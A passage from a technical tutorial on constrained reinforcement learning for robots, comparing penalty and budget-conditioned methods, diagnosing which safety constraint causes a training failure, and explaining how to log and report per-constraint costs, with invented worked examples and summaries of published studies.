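Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the current violation, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the worst violations in recent training data. The constant $p_i$ is the largest fraction of the reward that rule $i$ can remove. Suppose the robot moves at 0.30 m/s against a limit of 0.25, with $c_i^{\max} = 0.10$ and $p_i = 0.25$. Then $\delta = 0.125$, and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that step onward. After ten such steps, 26% remains. As the robot improves, $c_i^{\max}$ falls, so the same violation removes a larger fraction of the reward.

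One reward critic is enough, because the costs act only by shrinking the reward. However, the designer chooses $p_i$ and can no longer set a limit on the cost return, such as "at most 20 steps per episode". The formula also uses only the largest penalty at each step. If the penalty is 0.125 for the speed rule and 0.2 for a torque rule, the robot loses 0.2, and slowing down to meet the speed rule wouldn't reduce that loss.

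Rewards must also stay positive. If the expected total reward were negative, the robot could avoid future penalties by breaking a constraint. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore changed their penalty for high power use into a reward for low power use.

Five rules were hard, with $p_i = 1$, and covered falls, forceful contact by any part except the feet, foot impacts, and body height that was too low or too high. The other six were soft, and their $p_i$ rose during training from 0.05 to either 0.25 or 0.9. Over 4,096 test episodes of ten seconds each, the robot broke the rules for these shares of the time:

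| Constraint | Share of episode time |
|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.002% |
| Joint speed | 0.0% |
| Joint torque | 0.004% |
| Body speed | 0.08% |
| Body rotation | 0.02% |
| Uneven force across the feet | 0.005% |
| Each of the five hard rules | 0.0% |

Even the worst figure averages less than one control step per episode. The robot also placed its gripper within 4 cm of the target on average. The study is good evidence that one critic can handle many rules that a robot should almost never break. It doesn't show that one critic works better than several, because Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues didn't compare the two. They also had to make small changes to a standard PPO library.

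### Changing the limits after training

Most of these methods train a policy for one set of limits. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a policy that takes its limits as inputs, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires did. It trains offline, meaning that the agent learns from recorded runs without acting during training.

CORMA treats control as sequence prediction. It predicts the next action from the last 50 steps, the reward still to be earned, and the budget left for each cost. The circling robot would start an episode with its limits, $(20, 5)$, as its budgets. After three steps of speeding and one step out of bounds, the remaining budgets would be $(17, 4)$. The designer changes the limits by setting different initial budgets.

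She also needs a target for the reward. If the target is too high, the policy may exceed its budgets to reach it. CORMA chooses the target with a small expert network for each constraint, which predicts the reward still attainable from that constraint's remaining budget. Each prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. A router network looks at the state and the share of each budget that remains, and gives the experts weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. The combined distribution has the mean

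$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i / \sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose the speeding expert predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the boundary expert predicts 40 with a standard deviation of 5. With equal router weights, the target is 44. If the standard deviations were swapped, it would be 56, well above what the boundary expert predicts is attainable. The formula favours the more certain expert rather than the stricter one, so safety depends on the router learning good weights. Each expert also learns from runs with high reward and low cost on its own constraint, even if those runs broke other limits.

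Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on tasks with up to three constraints: a boundary or collision rule, a maximum speed and a minimum speed. On combinations of limits that appeared in the training data, CORMA met every limit in 26 of 30 cases. The four failures all involved three constraints and exceeded a limit by 9% or less. CCAC, an earlier method that also takes limits as inputs, met every limit in 20 of the 30 cases. Both methods succeeded in all 15 cases with two constraints, so CORMA did better only on tasks with three.

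They then tried unseen combinations of limits on nine tasks with three constraints. The comparison covered two kinds of sequence model, a Transformer and Mamba, with and without the experts:

| Version | Reward | Largest normalised cost | Tasks within all limits | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no experts | 85.2 | 1.85 | 0 of 9 | 0.008 |
| Mamba, no experts | 82.1 | 1.48 | 2 of 9 | 0.003 |
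| Transformer with experts | 81.9 | 1.20 | 3 of 9 | 0.010 |
| Mamba with experts (CORMA) | 82.4 | 0.97 | 9 of 9 | 0.005 |

The experts reduced the largest normalised cost with either model. Separate experts worked better than one expert for all the constraints. The single-expert version broke a limit on every task in the main comparison.

However, the unseen limits were close to seen ones, with a root-mean-square difference of at most 5% from a seen combination. If only one of three limits changed, it could move by up to about 9%, from 20 to between 18.3 and 21.7. CORMA's costs on these tasks were between 94% and 99% of the tightest limit, but the results table doesn't include the variation between runs. CCAC wasn't part of this test.

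A harder test on a drone task changed the limits by up to 15%. Ni and colleagues plot the drone's collision, high-speed and low-speed costs separately, and CORMA kept each one within its limit. On the car's circle task, CORMA exceeded a limit by 9%, but the tables give only the largest normalised cost, so they don't show which limit it was.

In another test, CORMA met all the target limits on all 12 tasks even after every recorded run that met them together had been removed, so it must have combined safe behaviour from different runs. But it doesn't check whether a requested combination of limits is possible, and a designer can enter limits that no policy could meet.

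CORMA takes 0.005 seconds to choose an action, compared with 0.008 for the Transformer without experts, a reported 37% cut in inference latency. The saving comes from Mamba, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the input, while the computation for a Transformer's attention grows with the square of that length. Every added constraint lengthens the input. The experts add 0.002 seconds. Because the timings are rounded to a thousandth of a second, the true cut could be anywhere from about 27% to 47%.

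### The methods side by side

For a problem with $k$ costs, the methods compare as follows, counting one critic for each gradient that CRPO and the barrier method need.

| Method | Start that breaks several limits | Critics | Number of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | Reduces one broken cost per update | $k + 1$ | Any number in the update rule |
| Log barrier (IPO) | Can't start | $k + 1$ | Any number in the formula |
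| Exact penalty (Sun and colleagues) | Reduces the total excess | $k + 1$ | Any number in theory |
| Trust region with gradient integration | Reduces all broken costs together | $k + 1$ | Several tested |
| Projection (FPMCO) | Projects towards each constraint set | Not given in the press notice | Several tested |
| Objective Suppression | Weakens the reward where risk is high | $k + 1$ | 2 tested |
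| Lexicographic ordering | Has no fixed limits to break | One per objective | Any number in theory |
| Constraints as Terminations | Takes away future reward | 1 | 11 tested |
| CORMA | Learns from recorded runs | None, but $k$ experts and a router | 3 tested |

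## Finding which constraint causes a failure

A robot trained with any of these methods may still break a rule or fail at its task. Six causes are likely, and each needs a different repair. The penalty on a rule may still be too weak. One limit may be impossible to meet, or the robot may be able to meet each limit separately but not all of them together. A critic may underestimate the cost, or the cost formula may leave out the real hazard. The robot may never have tried the behaviour that would solve the problem.

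### Six causes and their signs

In the table, critic error is the gap between the cost that a critic predicts and the cost that the robot then incurs.

| Cause | Component costs | Multipliers | Reward | Critic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty still too weak | One is above its limit but falling | That cost's multiplier is rising | High, then falling | Small |
| One limit out of reach | One levels off above its limit | That cost's multiplier keeps rising | Falls as the penalty grows | Small at first, but can grow with the penalty |
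| Limits incompatible | Several stay above their limits, or one falls as another rises | Two or more keep rising | Often collapses | Small at first, but can grow with the penalties |
| Poor cost estimate | One is above its limit, though its critic predicts less | Depends on whether measured or predicted costs drive the update | High | Large for that cost |
| Cost misses the hazard | All are within their limits | Steady or zero | High | Small |
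| Too little exploration | Near zero, or stuck above a limit | Zero, or rising | Low | Small in the states the robot visits |

A weak penalty and an unreachable limit look the same early in training because both produce a cost above its limit and a rising multiplier. Longer training can show which one is the cause. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes infeasibility to an imperfectly trained policy or a badly designed constraint. In one of its examples, extending training from 50 steps to 10,000 essentially removed the infeasibility, so the constraint was not the cause.

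Too little exploration can make a robot look safe. If the circling robot stands still, its speeding and boundary costs are zero and both multipliers fall to zero, so the low reward is the only sign of failure. Under a minimum-speed rule, the same robot breaks the limit on every step, and the rising multiplier makes the limit look impossible to meet.

A missing hazard leaves no sign in the log unless the designer also records quantities that have no limit.

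### When the total hides the problem

Suppose the designer trains the circling robot with one limit of 25 on its total cost, but also records each component. Speeding adds 1 point to the cost per step, and leaving the boundary adds 3. The invented log below gives averages per episode.

| Checkpoint | Speeding | Boundary | Total | Shared multiplier | Extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3 | 63 | 0.8 | 69 |
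| 2 | 42 | 6 | 48 | 1.4 | 60 |
| 3 | 28 | 9 | 37 | 1.8 | 55 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 1.9 | 52 |

The total falls at every checkpoint and ends within its limit, but the robot now spends 14 steps out of bounds, almost three times as many as the designer wanted. Without the component columns, the run would look successful.

The multiplier explains the change. Once it passes 1, the penalty for speeding exceeds the reward, but a step out of bounds still brings a net gain until the multiplier reaches 3. The robot therefore stops speeding but goes out of bounds more often. The penalty for going out of bounds is too weak, but the shared multiplier has stopped rising because the total safety cost is within its limit, whereas a separate boundary multiplier would keep rising.

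### A log that fits two causes

In a second invented run, the designer uses separate limits of 20 and 5, and a critic for each cost.

| Checkpoint | Speeding | Boundary | Predicted boundary cost | Speeding multiplier | Boundary multiplier | Extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 0 | 5.0 | 42 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 | 9.3 | 35 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0 | 13.3 | 33 |
| 4 | 5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 17.3 | 32 |

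The boundary rule is clearly the one that fails. The penalty probably isn't too small, since it is 17.3 and a step outside can earn at most 3 points. The critic probably isn't the cause either, because its predictions are accurate. The speeding constraint has plenty of slack and a multiplier of zero, so the speed limit probably isn't what keeps the robot outside.

Two causes remain. The limit of 5 may be impossible to meet, for example because each episode starts with the robot outside the line and it needs nine steps to drive in. Or the robot may never have tried a slow, tight turn that would keep it inside. Both would produce a flat cost and a rising multiplier, so logging more of the same data won't help tell them apart.

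The designer could try to calculate a lower bound on the cost. If the robot starts 0.9 metres outside and can cover at most 0.1 metres per step, no training will bring the cost much below 9. She could also steer the robot by hand or start training from a scripted controller. If either method reliably produces laps with only 4 steps outside, the limit is feasible. Failing to find such a lap is much weaker evidence that the limit is infeasible, because a later attempt might succeed.

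### Training with fewer or looser constraints

The simplest experiment is to train with each constraint alone. If the robot still can't meet a limit, the other limits aren't the cause. Removing the reward as well turns the run into a search for the lowest possible cost, although the robot may explore less without a reward.

Constraints that an agent can meet separately may still be incompatible, but a failure with all of them together doesn't prove that they conflict. Roy and colleagues trained their game character for 3 million steps with each of its five constraints separately, and it met each one. When they trained it with all five, it met the constraints but failed the task. It did both after they added a success constraint, so the requirements were compatible and the earlier training had been inadequate.

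The designer can also start with all the constraints and remove one at a time. If removing a constraint lets the robot meet the rest, that constraint is part of every conflict. But suppose the minimum speed conflicts with the maximum speed, and the boundary separately conflicts with a requirement to stay near a charger outside it. Removing any one constraint still leaves a conflict, so all four tests fail and none of the constraints appears responsible.

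Relaxing a limit by a fixed amount gives a more graded result. Allowing one more step of speeding gains 1 point, and allowing one more step out of bounds gains 3, in line with the robot's optimal multipliers. Relaxing each limit by 10% instead allows 2 more steps of speeding but only half a step out of bounds, for gains of 2 and 1.5 points. The choice of amounts can therefore change which limit looks more restrictive, so the designer should relax each limit by an amount she would consider allowing.

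Small changes are also hard to detect. If returns vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, she needs about 22 runs at each setting for a gain of 3 points to be twice its standard error. A larger relaxation needs fewer runs, but it is a less reliable guide to how much return she would gain by slightly relaxing the original limit.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) proposes a way to adapt quickly to new cost functions by learning the environment's dynamics separately from its costs and rewards. This might reduce the compute needed for removal tests, but the adapted policies would still need checking against fully trained ones.

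### Finding a smallest incompatible set

When many constraints fail together, the designer wants a small group that explains the conflict. A standard method from mathematical optimisation, the deletion filter, takes one test per constraint:

1. Start with all the constraints.
2. Leave one out and test whether the robot can meet the rest.
3. If it can't, discard that constraint permanently. If it can, put it back.
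4. Repeat for each of the other constraints.

Suppose the rules are a maximum speed, a minimum speed, a boundary and a ban on touching a vase, and only the two speed rules conflict. Leaving out either speed rule makes the remaining rules feasible, so the designer puts it back. Leaving out the boundary or the vase rule doesn't remove the conflict, so the designer discards both. The two speed rules remain after four tests.

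The remaining set is minimal, which means that removing any one of its constraints makes the others feasible. It may not be the smallest conflicting set. If three constraints form one conflict and two others form another, the filter can return either, depending on the order of the tests. The designer can guarantee finding the smallest set by testing every constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on until a group fails. With the lunar robot's eleven constraints, testing single constraints and pairs takes 66 tests, and testing all groups takes 2,047.

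Each test may need several training runs. At five runs per test, the deletion filter takes 55 runs for eleven constraints, and checking each constraint alone and every pair takes 330. Testing in groups can save runs when the conflict involves few constraints, because if a test of half the constraints fails, the other half doesn't need to be tested.

All these counts assume that training gives the right answer. If the robot fails to find a feasible policy that exists, the filter discards a constraint it should have kept. The filter could have made this mistake with the game character's five rules and the requirement to reach the goal, reporting a conflict among requirements that a later agent met together. The designer should retest the final set with more training and different starting policies before changing a limit.

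### Why multipliers can mislead

Some theory supports blaming the constraint with the largest multiplier, but this doesn't replace these tests. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) states that the vector of multipliers has infinite norm when the problem is infeasible. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives more specific information by using a separate multiplier for each state. A multiplier of zero indicates that the constraint is inactive in that state, a finite positive multiplier indicates that the state is on the edge of the feasible region, and a multiplier that grows without bound indicates that the state is infeasible.

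However, the multiplier can't reach infinity in a finite training run, and a large one can have a harmless cause. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) points out that agents usually violate their constraints at the start of training because they must first learn the task. The multiplier's eventual size therefore depends on how quickly the agent learns to comply. A feasible constraint that the agent is slow to satisfy may lead to the same collapse as the game character's impossible constraint.

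A multiplier also reflects past violations. Suppose the robot speeds for 10 steps more than its limit allows, for 100 updates, with a step size of 0.005. The multiplier rises from 0 to 5. The robot then learns to speed for 2 steps fewer than the limit allows, and the multiplier falls by 0.01 per update. If the correct value is 1, the multiplier takes 400 updates to reach it, and until then it is too high an estimate of how much the limit reduces reward.

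Duplicate constraints cause a different error. If the designer enters the speed limit twice, the reward and penalties determine only the sum of the two multipliers. If that sum is 1, the pairs $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$ all give the same penalty. The final pair depends on the multipliers' starting values. If they start at 0 and 0.6, both rise by 0.2 and stop at 0.2 and 0.8, so one copy seems to account for four times as much of the penalty as the other.

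Removing either copy leaves the best reward unchanged, because the remaining multiplier can rise to 1. Removing both lets the robot speed freely. So removing constraints one at a time would make it seem that neither copy matters, while comparing the multipliers would make one seem much more important than the other. Constraints that nearly coincide at the current policy cause milder versions of both problems.

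### Relaxing limits according to their price

If the constraints really are incompatible, the designer has to relax something. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make this part of training. The designer supplies a function $h$ that says how undesirable each relaxation is. If $\xi_i$ is the amount added to limit $i$, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi,\,\xi} \; J_r(\pi) - h(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i + \xi_i.$$

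Each limit loosens until one more unit would add no more reward than it adds to the penalty $h$. At that point, the limit's multiplier equals the slope of $h$. For the circling robot with $h(\xi) = 0.1(\xi_1^2 + \xi_2^2)$, this gives $1 = 0.2\,\xi_1$ and $3 = 0.2\,\xi_2$, so the speeding limit rises by 5, from 20 to 25, and the boundary limit rises by 15, from 5 to 20.

That is bad for the people on the other side of the boundary. The method loosens the boundary more because crossing it earns more reward, and this $h$ does not account for crossings being more harmful. If the designer multiplies the boundary's part of $h$ by 15, its limit rises only to 6. She still has to specify how much each relaxation matters, though she no longer has to guess which limits are feasible.

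Ding and colleagues tested the method on small problems. In one, a robot had to spend at least a set amount of time in each of two areas while maximising its time in a third, and the initial limits were infeasible. Without relaxation, the trained robot neglected the third area, where it earned its reward. With relaxation, it divided its time among all three. In a simpler version with three locations, the method relaxed one limit more than the other, which gives the designer some idea of which limit causes the difficulty. However, the method doesn't identify a minimal conflict, since it can loosen a limit merely because doing so earns reward.

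### When the critic predicts too little cost

The tests so far change the constraints. To detect a poor cost estimate, the designer instead freezes the policy, runs it many times from the same states, and compares each critic's prediction with the average measured cost. The prediction and the measurement must use the same discount factor, or they will differ even if the critic is perfect.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, explain why the critic tends to underestimate costs. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. If the agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, which averages 4.5. The errors average zero for each action,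 but choosing the minimum favours estimates that are too low. When the critic learns from its own estimates of later states, the error spreads to earlier states.

In tests of Constrained Policy Optimization and the Lagrangian method with the damped controller, the critics' cost estimates were consistently lower than the average costs over 1,000 episodes in several environments. To reduce this bias, MICE stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost near them. With MICE, the bias moved towards zero and the agents broke their limits less often.

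The extra cost could also deter the agent for reasons unrelated to the critic's bias. To test whether any added cost would work, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with constants. Agents broke the constraint more often with a constant of 5 than with 3, so raising every estimate by the same amount isn't a reliable fix. They used a single constraint, so they didn't test whether one component's critic can be badly wrong while the others are accurate.

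The bias may be worse in off-policy methods, which learn from stored actions of earlier policies. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a Lagrangian version of the SAC algorithm severely underestimated costs and satisfied constraints poorly. The paper replaces the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate based on several critics. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* also attributes constraint violations in off-policy methods to underestimated costs.

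Whether the multiplier rises or falls can depend on which cost is used to update it. Suppose the boundary limit is 5, the measured cost is 8 and the critic predicts 4. Using the measured cost raises the multiplier, which partly makes up for the critic's error, while using the prediction lowers it even though the robot is breaking the limit. A multiplier that falls while the measured cost is above its limit is therefore a strong sign of a bad estimate.

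### Two temperature limits in a power plant

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to adjust the output of a simulated nuclear plant to changing demand. The agent had to keep a heat exchanger's inlet temperature above a minimum and its outlet temperature below a maximum. Each limit had its own binary cost and multiplier, and the training curves plot both separately.

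They compared learned multipliers with fixed ones on 30 test episodes:

| Multipliers | Share of time in violation | Mean distance beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37.0% | 0.6652 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% | 0.2611 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% | 0.00005 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% | 0.00004 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% | 0.00010 |
| Learned | 0.15% | 0.00003 |

In the first three rows, violations fall sharply as the penalty grows, as expected if the penalty was too weak. Raising it above 0.3 makes little difference. The learned multipliers ended close to 0.4 and 0.5, so their small advantage over those fixed values may be due to chance. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

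The distance column shows how severe the violations are, which binary costs don't. But both test measures combine the inlet and outlet temperatures, so we can't tell from them which temperature was out of range for 37% of the time.

Sun and colleagues allowed the multipliers in this study only to rise, to stop the agent from swinging between safe and unsafe policies. As a result, the final values reflect every violation during training. A temperature that violated its constraint only in the first few epochs still has a large multiplier at the end.

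The agent learned in a simplified model of the plant because one run of the full simulator takes days. When Sun and colleagues moved it to the full simulator, it followed demand until the inlet temperature approached its limit. Its actions then began to oscillate, which made other parts of the plant unstable. The separate temperature record shows where the trouble started but not why. Sun and colleagues suggest that the simplified model, built from data with only smooth changes, missed how sharply the reactor's power responds to abrupt ones. If they are right, the fault was in the training environment, and changing the inlet's limit or multiplier would not have fixed it.

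### Diagnosis with decomposed value functions

Component critics can also show which rule is driving the agent's choices. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed this idea for rewards with several parts, not for safety costs. Their method learns a value for each part and measures a part's influence by how much the policy's next step would change without it. For a weighted sum, this reduces to

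$$I_i = \eta\,\lvert w_i \rvert\, \lVert \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \rVert,$$

where $w_i$ is the part's weight, $\eta$ is a step size, and the gradient measures how steeply the predicted value changes with the action. For a safety cost, $|w_i|$ would be the multiplier.

Suppose the circling robot is near the line, and a small turn of the wheel changes the predicted reward by 4, the speeding cost by 1 and the boundary cost by 3. If the multipliers are 1 for speeding and 2 for the boundary, the influences of the reward, speeding and the boundary are 4, 1 and 6, so the boundary accounts for 55% of the total. A large cost has no influence if every action leads to the same amount of it.

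In one example, a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground stood still early in training. The penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot's predicted forward reward was near zero, which suggested that the penalty was preventing exploration. MacGlashan and colleagues cut the weight on falling to 0.01 and raised it gradually towards 1. Over ten trials, the robot made more forward progress early in training. Starting with a low weight on a safety cost would cause more violations at first, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

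Comparing predictions with results exposed a different fault in a spacecraft landing task. Predictions for most parts of the reward were accurate, but the predicted landing reward stayed flat at the end of the episode. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving that reward, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait. Adding a timer to the observations reduced the prediction error over the last 25 steps from 5.61 to 1.05. A single value for the whole reward would have made the problem harder to locate.

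These are illustrative examples on familiar tasks. MacGlashan and colleagues, the power-plant study and the work on underestimated costs didn't compare designers who had component values with designers who had only a total, so none of them shows that component logs speed up diagnosis, though that is plausible.

Component values also describe only the current policy. They can't predict what the robot would do after retraining with a different weight, so removal and relaxation tests are still needed. Using component values can also impair learning. With a simulated four-legged robot, episodes occasionally ended early, which caused large errors in the component values and made learning worse. Balancing the components' gradients fixed this, but on another task it slowed training from 142 steps per second to 26. The ordinary algorithm ran at 174.

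## Reporting the cost of each constraint during training

Component costs help to explain a failure only if the training log kept them separate from the start.

### Five quantities for each component

Let $X_{i,e}$ be the total of component $i$ in episode $e$. A log covering the latest $E$ episodes needs five numbers per component:

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | $\bar X_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e X_{i,e}$ |
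| Ratio to the limit | $\bar X_i / d_i$ |
| Share of episodes above the limit | Fraction of the $E$ episodes with $X_{i,e} > d_i$ |
| Cost rate, $\rho_i$ | All cost of component $i$ since training began, divided by all environment steps |
| Multiplier, $\lambda_i$ | Current penalty weight |

The mean estimates the undiscounted cost return $J_i$, but it can hide rare, severe episodes. A robot that spends 100 steps out of bounds in one episode out of 20, and none in the others, has the same mean of 5 as a robot that spends 5 steps out of bounds in every episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, both also have a cost rate of 0.005. But the share of episodes above the limit is 5% for the first robot and 0% for the second.

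The share doesn't measure how far the robot exceeds the limit. A robot that spends 6 steps outside in every episode has a share of 100%. It's therefore worth also reporting the average cost of the episodes above the limit, which is 6 for this robot and 100 for the erratic one. A robot that uses its full limit will usually exceed it in some episodes, so a share above zero isn't a failure in itself.

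All these numbers except the cost rate and the multiplier depend on how many episodes the log covers. A log of 20 episodes has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of containing none of the erratic robot's bad episodes, in which case the logged mean and share are both zero.

### Cost rate

Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate to measure safety over a whole training run. They argue that the measure should count everything the agent did while learning, rather than only its behaviour in separate tests. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events happened per step. The rate is easier to interpret than a total, and it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths.

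The cost rate has a simple relation to the limit. If an average episode has $T$ steps, the average training episode met constraint $i$ when

$$\rho_i\, T \le d_i.$$

In 1,000-step episodes, the circling robot's limits of 20 for speeding and 5 for the boundary correspond to cost rates of 0.02 and 0.005 per step. A single rate for both rules would have the same weakness as a summed limit.

Final cost and cost rate can rank algorithms differently. In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues tested adjustable multipliers with PPO and with TRPO, a related algorithm that limits the size of each policy change. The TRPO version finished with 1.8% of unmodified PPO's excess cost, and the PPO version finished with 2.6%. But the TRPO version had a higher cost rate, at 26.5% of unmodified PPO's compared with 24.5%. These differences are small given that there were only three training runs per task.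 The cost rates are much larger than the excesses partly because they also count costs below the limit.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate doesn't show oscillation. Suppose one robot spends 5 steps outside in every episode, while another alternates between 100 episodes with none and 100 episodes with 10. Both have a cost rate of 0.005, but the second robot's policy is unstable. The designer can detect this by plotting the mean for each block of training episodes, or by recording the share of blocks above the limit, which is 0% for the stable robot and 50% for the unstable one.

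A long run can hide early violations by averaging them over more steps. If a robot has a cost rate of 0.05 for its first million steps and 0.001 after that, its overall rate is 0.0255 after 2 million steps and 0.0059 after 10 million, even though the total number of unsafe steps has risen from 51,000 to 59,000. Comparisons are most reliable between runs of equal length.

### Consecutive cost steps

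Neither the mean nor the cost rate depends on how violations are spaced within an episode. A robot that crosses the boundary six times for one step each gets the same cost as one that stays outside for six steps in a row. A measure from 2024, expected maximum consecutive cost steps, separates occasional violations from prolonged ones. In its simplest form, it is the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode, averaged over training. The longest run is one step for the first robot and six for the second.

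The longest run of consecutive violations can differ between the individual components and the combined cost. In the earlier ten-step example, the robot sped on steps 3 to 6 and was out of bounds on steps 5 to 8. The longest run is 4 steps for each component but 6 for the any-violation indicator, although the robot never broke either rule for six steps in a row. If the harm comes from one rule, such as a motor overheating at high speed, only the longest run for that component matters. The combined figure still shows how long the robot went without a safe step.

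With a graded cost, even a tiny violation extends the run, so the designer may want to set a minimum size for a violation to count. A brief return to safety resets the count, so a robot that spends 50 steps outside the safe region, one inside and 49 more outside has a longest run of 50.

The average of this measure over episodes still hides oscillation between them. In the example above, if each robot's steps outside come in one stretch, the stable robot's longest run is always 5 and the unstable robot's alternates between 0 and 10, so both average 5.

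### Comparing policies with one score

Suppose three policies for the circling robot finish training with these cost returns:

| Policy | Speeding (limit 20) | Boundary (limit 5) | Sum | Ratios to limits | Largest normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 1 | 25 | 1.2, 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.5, 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 19 | 5 | 24 | 0.95, 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only C meets both separate limits. B spends twice as long out of bounds as the designer allows, even though all three meet a combined limit of 25 and B ranks as the safest by the sum.

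The largest normalised cost, which Ni and colleagues call Cost-N, gets this right, since only C scores 1 or less:

$$\text{Cost-N} = \max_i \frac{J_i}{d_i}.$$

The score is undefined for a limit of zero.

A score of 1.2 doesn't show which limits a policy broke. Policy A has this score with cost returns of $(24, 1)$, but policies with $(24, 6)$ and $(5, 6)$ would have it too. The policy with $(24, 6)$ breaks both limits by 20%, while the one with $(5, 6)$ breaks only the boundary limit and rarely speeds, so these policies need different fixes.

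The score also depends on whether the experimenter takes the maximum before or after averaging across runs. Suppose one training run ends with cost returns of $(24, 2)$ and another with $(12, 6)$. Each run's largest normalised cost is 1.2, so taking the maximum first gives an average score of 1.2. Averaging the cost returns first gives $(18, 4)$, for a score of 0.9. Taking the maximum first never gives a lower score than averaging first. Ni and colleagues describe their main results as maximum costs "averaged over 5 seeds and 20 episodes", which doesn't fully specify the order.

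### Training costs and evaluation costs

Experimenters often pause training at intervals to run the current policy in separate evaluation episodes. The costs from these episodes estimate how the policy would behave in use, while the training costs measure the harm done in learning it. The evaluation costs matter more if the robot learns in a simulator, but both matter if it learns in a warehouse, where a violation during evaluation does as much damage as one during training.

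The same policy can have different costs in training and evaluation. Agents usually choose actions partly at random during training, and many evaluations remove this randomness. A robot that drives 5 cm inside the boundary may drift over the line in training but stay inside during evaluation. Conversely, a policy that has to randomise to meet its limit may break that limit in evaluation if it always takes the most likely action. A results table should therefore state how the policy chose its actions.

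### Averaging over seeds and tasks

A seed sets the random numbers for one training run, so runs with different seeds show how much the results depend on chance. Suppose three seeds give cost returns of $(18, 4)$, $(19, 5)$ and $(23, 3)$. Their average, $(20, 4)$, meets both limits, but the robot from the last run speeds too much. The designer will use one trained robot rather than the average of three, so it is worth reporting how many runs meet every limit as well as the mean.

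It is easy to miss a problem with only three seeds. If one training run in five fails, there is a 51% chance that three runs all succeed and an 11% chance that ten runs do.

Averages over tasks can conceal failures too. Ray and colleagues divided each result by PPO's on the same task before averaging. Two of the averages given earlier, a return of 24% for PPO with a multiplier and an excess cost of 59% for Constrained Policy Optimization, hide large differences between robots. In this table, PPO's value is 1:

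| Robot | Return, PPO with multiplier | Excess cost, Constrained Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.361 |
| Four-legged | 0.0 | 1.065 |
| All 18 tasks | 0.24 | 0.593 |

The average return of 0.24 combines somewhat higher returns with the two simple robots and essentially no return with the four-legged one. The average excess of 0.593 likewise includes a robot that exceeded its limit by more than PPO, which ignored the costs.

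Dividing by PPO's result becomes risky when each rule has its own cost. The normalised excess for component $i$ would be

$$\frac{\max(0,\; J_i - d_i)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_i^{\text{PPO}} - d_i)}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-6}.$$

PPO may violate some constraints in a task and satisfy others, which causes a problem when an agent's excess over a limit is divided by PPO's excess. If PPO averages 4 steps out of bounds against a limit of 5, it has no excess, so the denominator is set to its minimum of one millionth. An agent that averages 5.1 steps then scores 100,000 on that constraint, which would dominate the average over all tasks. Dividing the agent's excess by the limit avoids this. It is also useful to count the tasks in which an agent met every limit, because a large success can't offset a failure in that count.

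### What OmniSafe logs

OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, logs the return, cost and length of each finished episode. Its base class also logs the cost critic's average prediction and loss, among other training statistics. The base class does not log the cost rate, the component costs or a multiplier, but algorithms built on it can register more entries.

The documentation describes the logged cost as the average for the epoch (one round of data collection), but the code averages it over a window of the last 50 entries. Suppose each epoch has 20 episodes and the true cost jumps from 5 to 25. After one epoch at the new level, the logged cost is 13, although the average for that epoch is 25.

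The rollout code also doesn't log the cost of episodes that the end of an epoch cuts short. With epochs of 2,500 steps and episodes of 1,000 steps, the log omits the last 500 steps of every epoch, so a cost rate calculated from it would leave out a fifth of the training.

Component costs from Safety-Gymnasium do reach the library. OmniSafe's environment class passes on the `info` dictionary that contains them, but the logging code takes only the return and the combined cost. A designer might expect to log them by reading `info` at every step, but two wrappers, layers of code around the environment, can cause errors:

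- OmniSafe's `AutoReset` wrapper starts a new episode as soon as the old one ends. It returns the new episode's `info` and stores the old one under `final_info`. Code that looks for costs only in `info` misses the last step of every episode. If a collision ends the episode, every collision falls on that last step, so the robot's recorded collision cost is always zero. The combined cost is still correct because the wrapper returns it separately.
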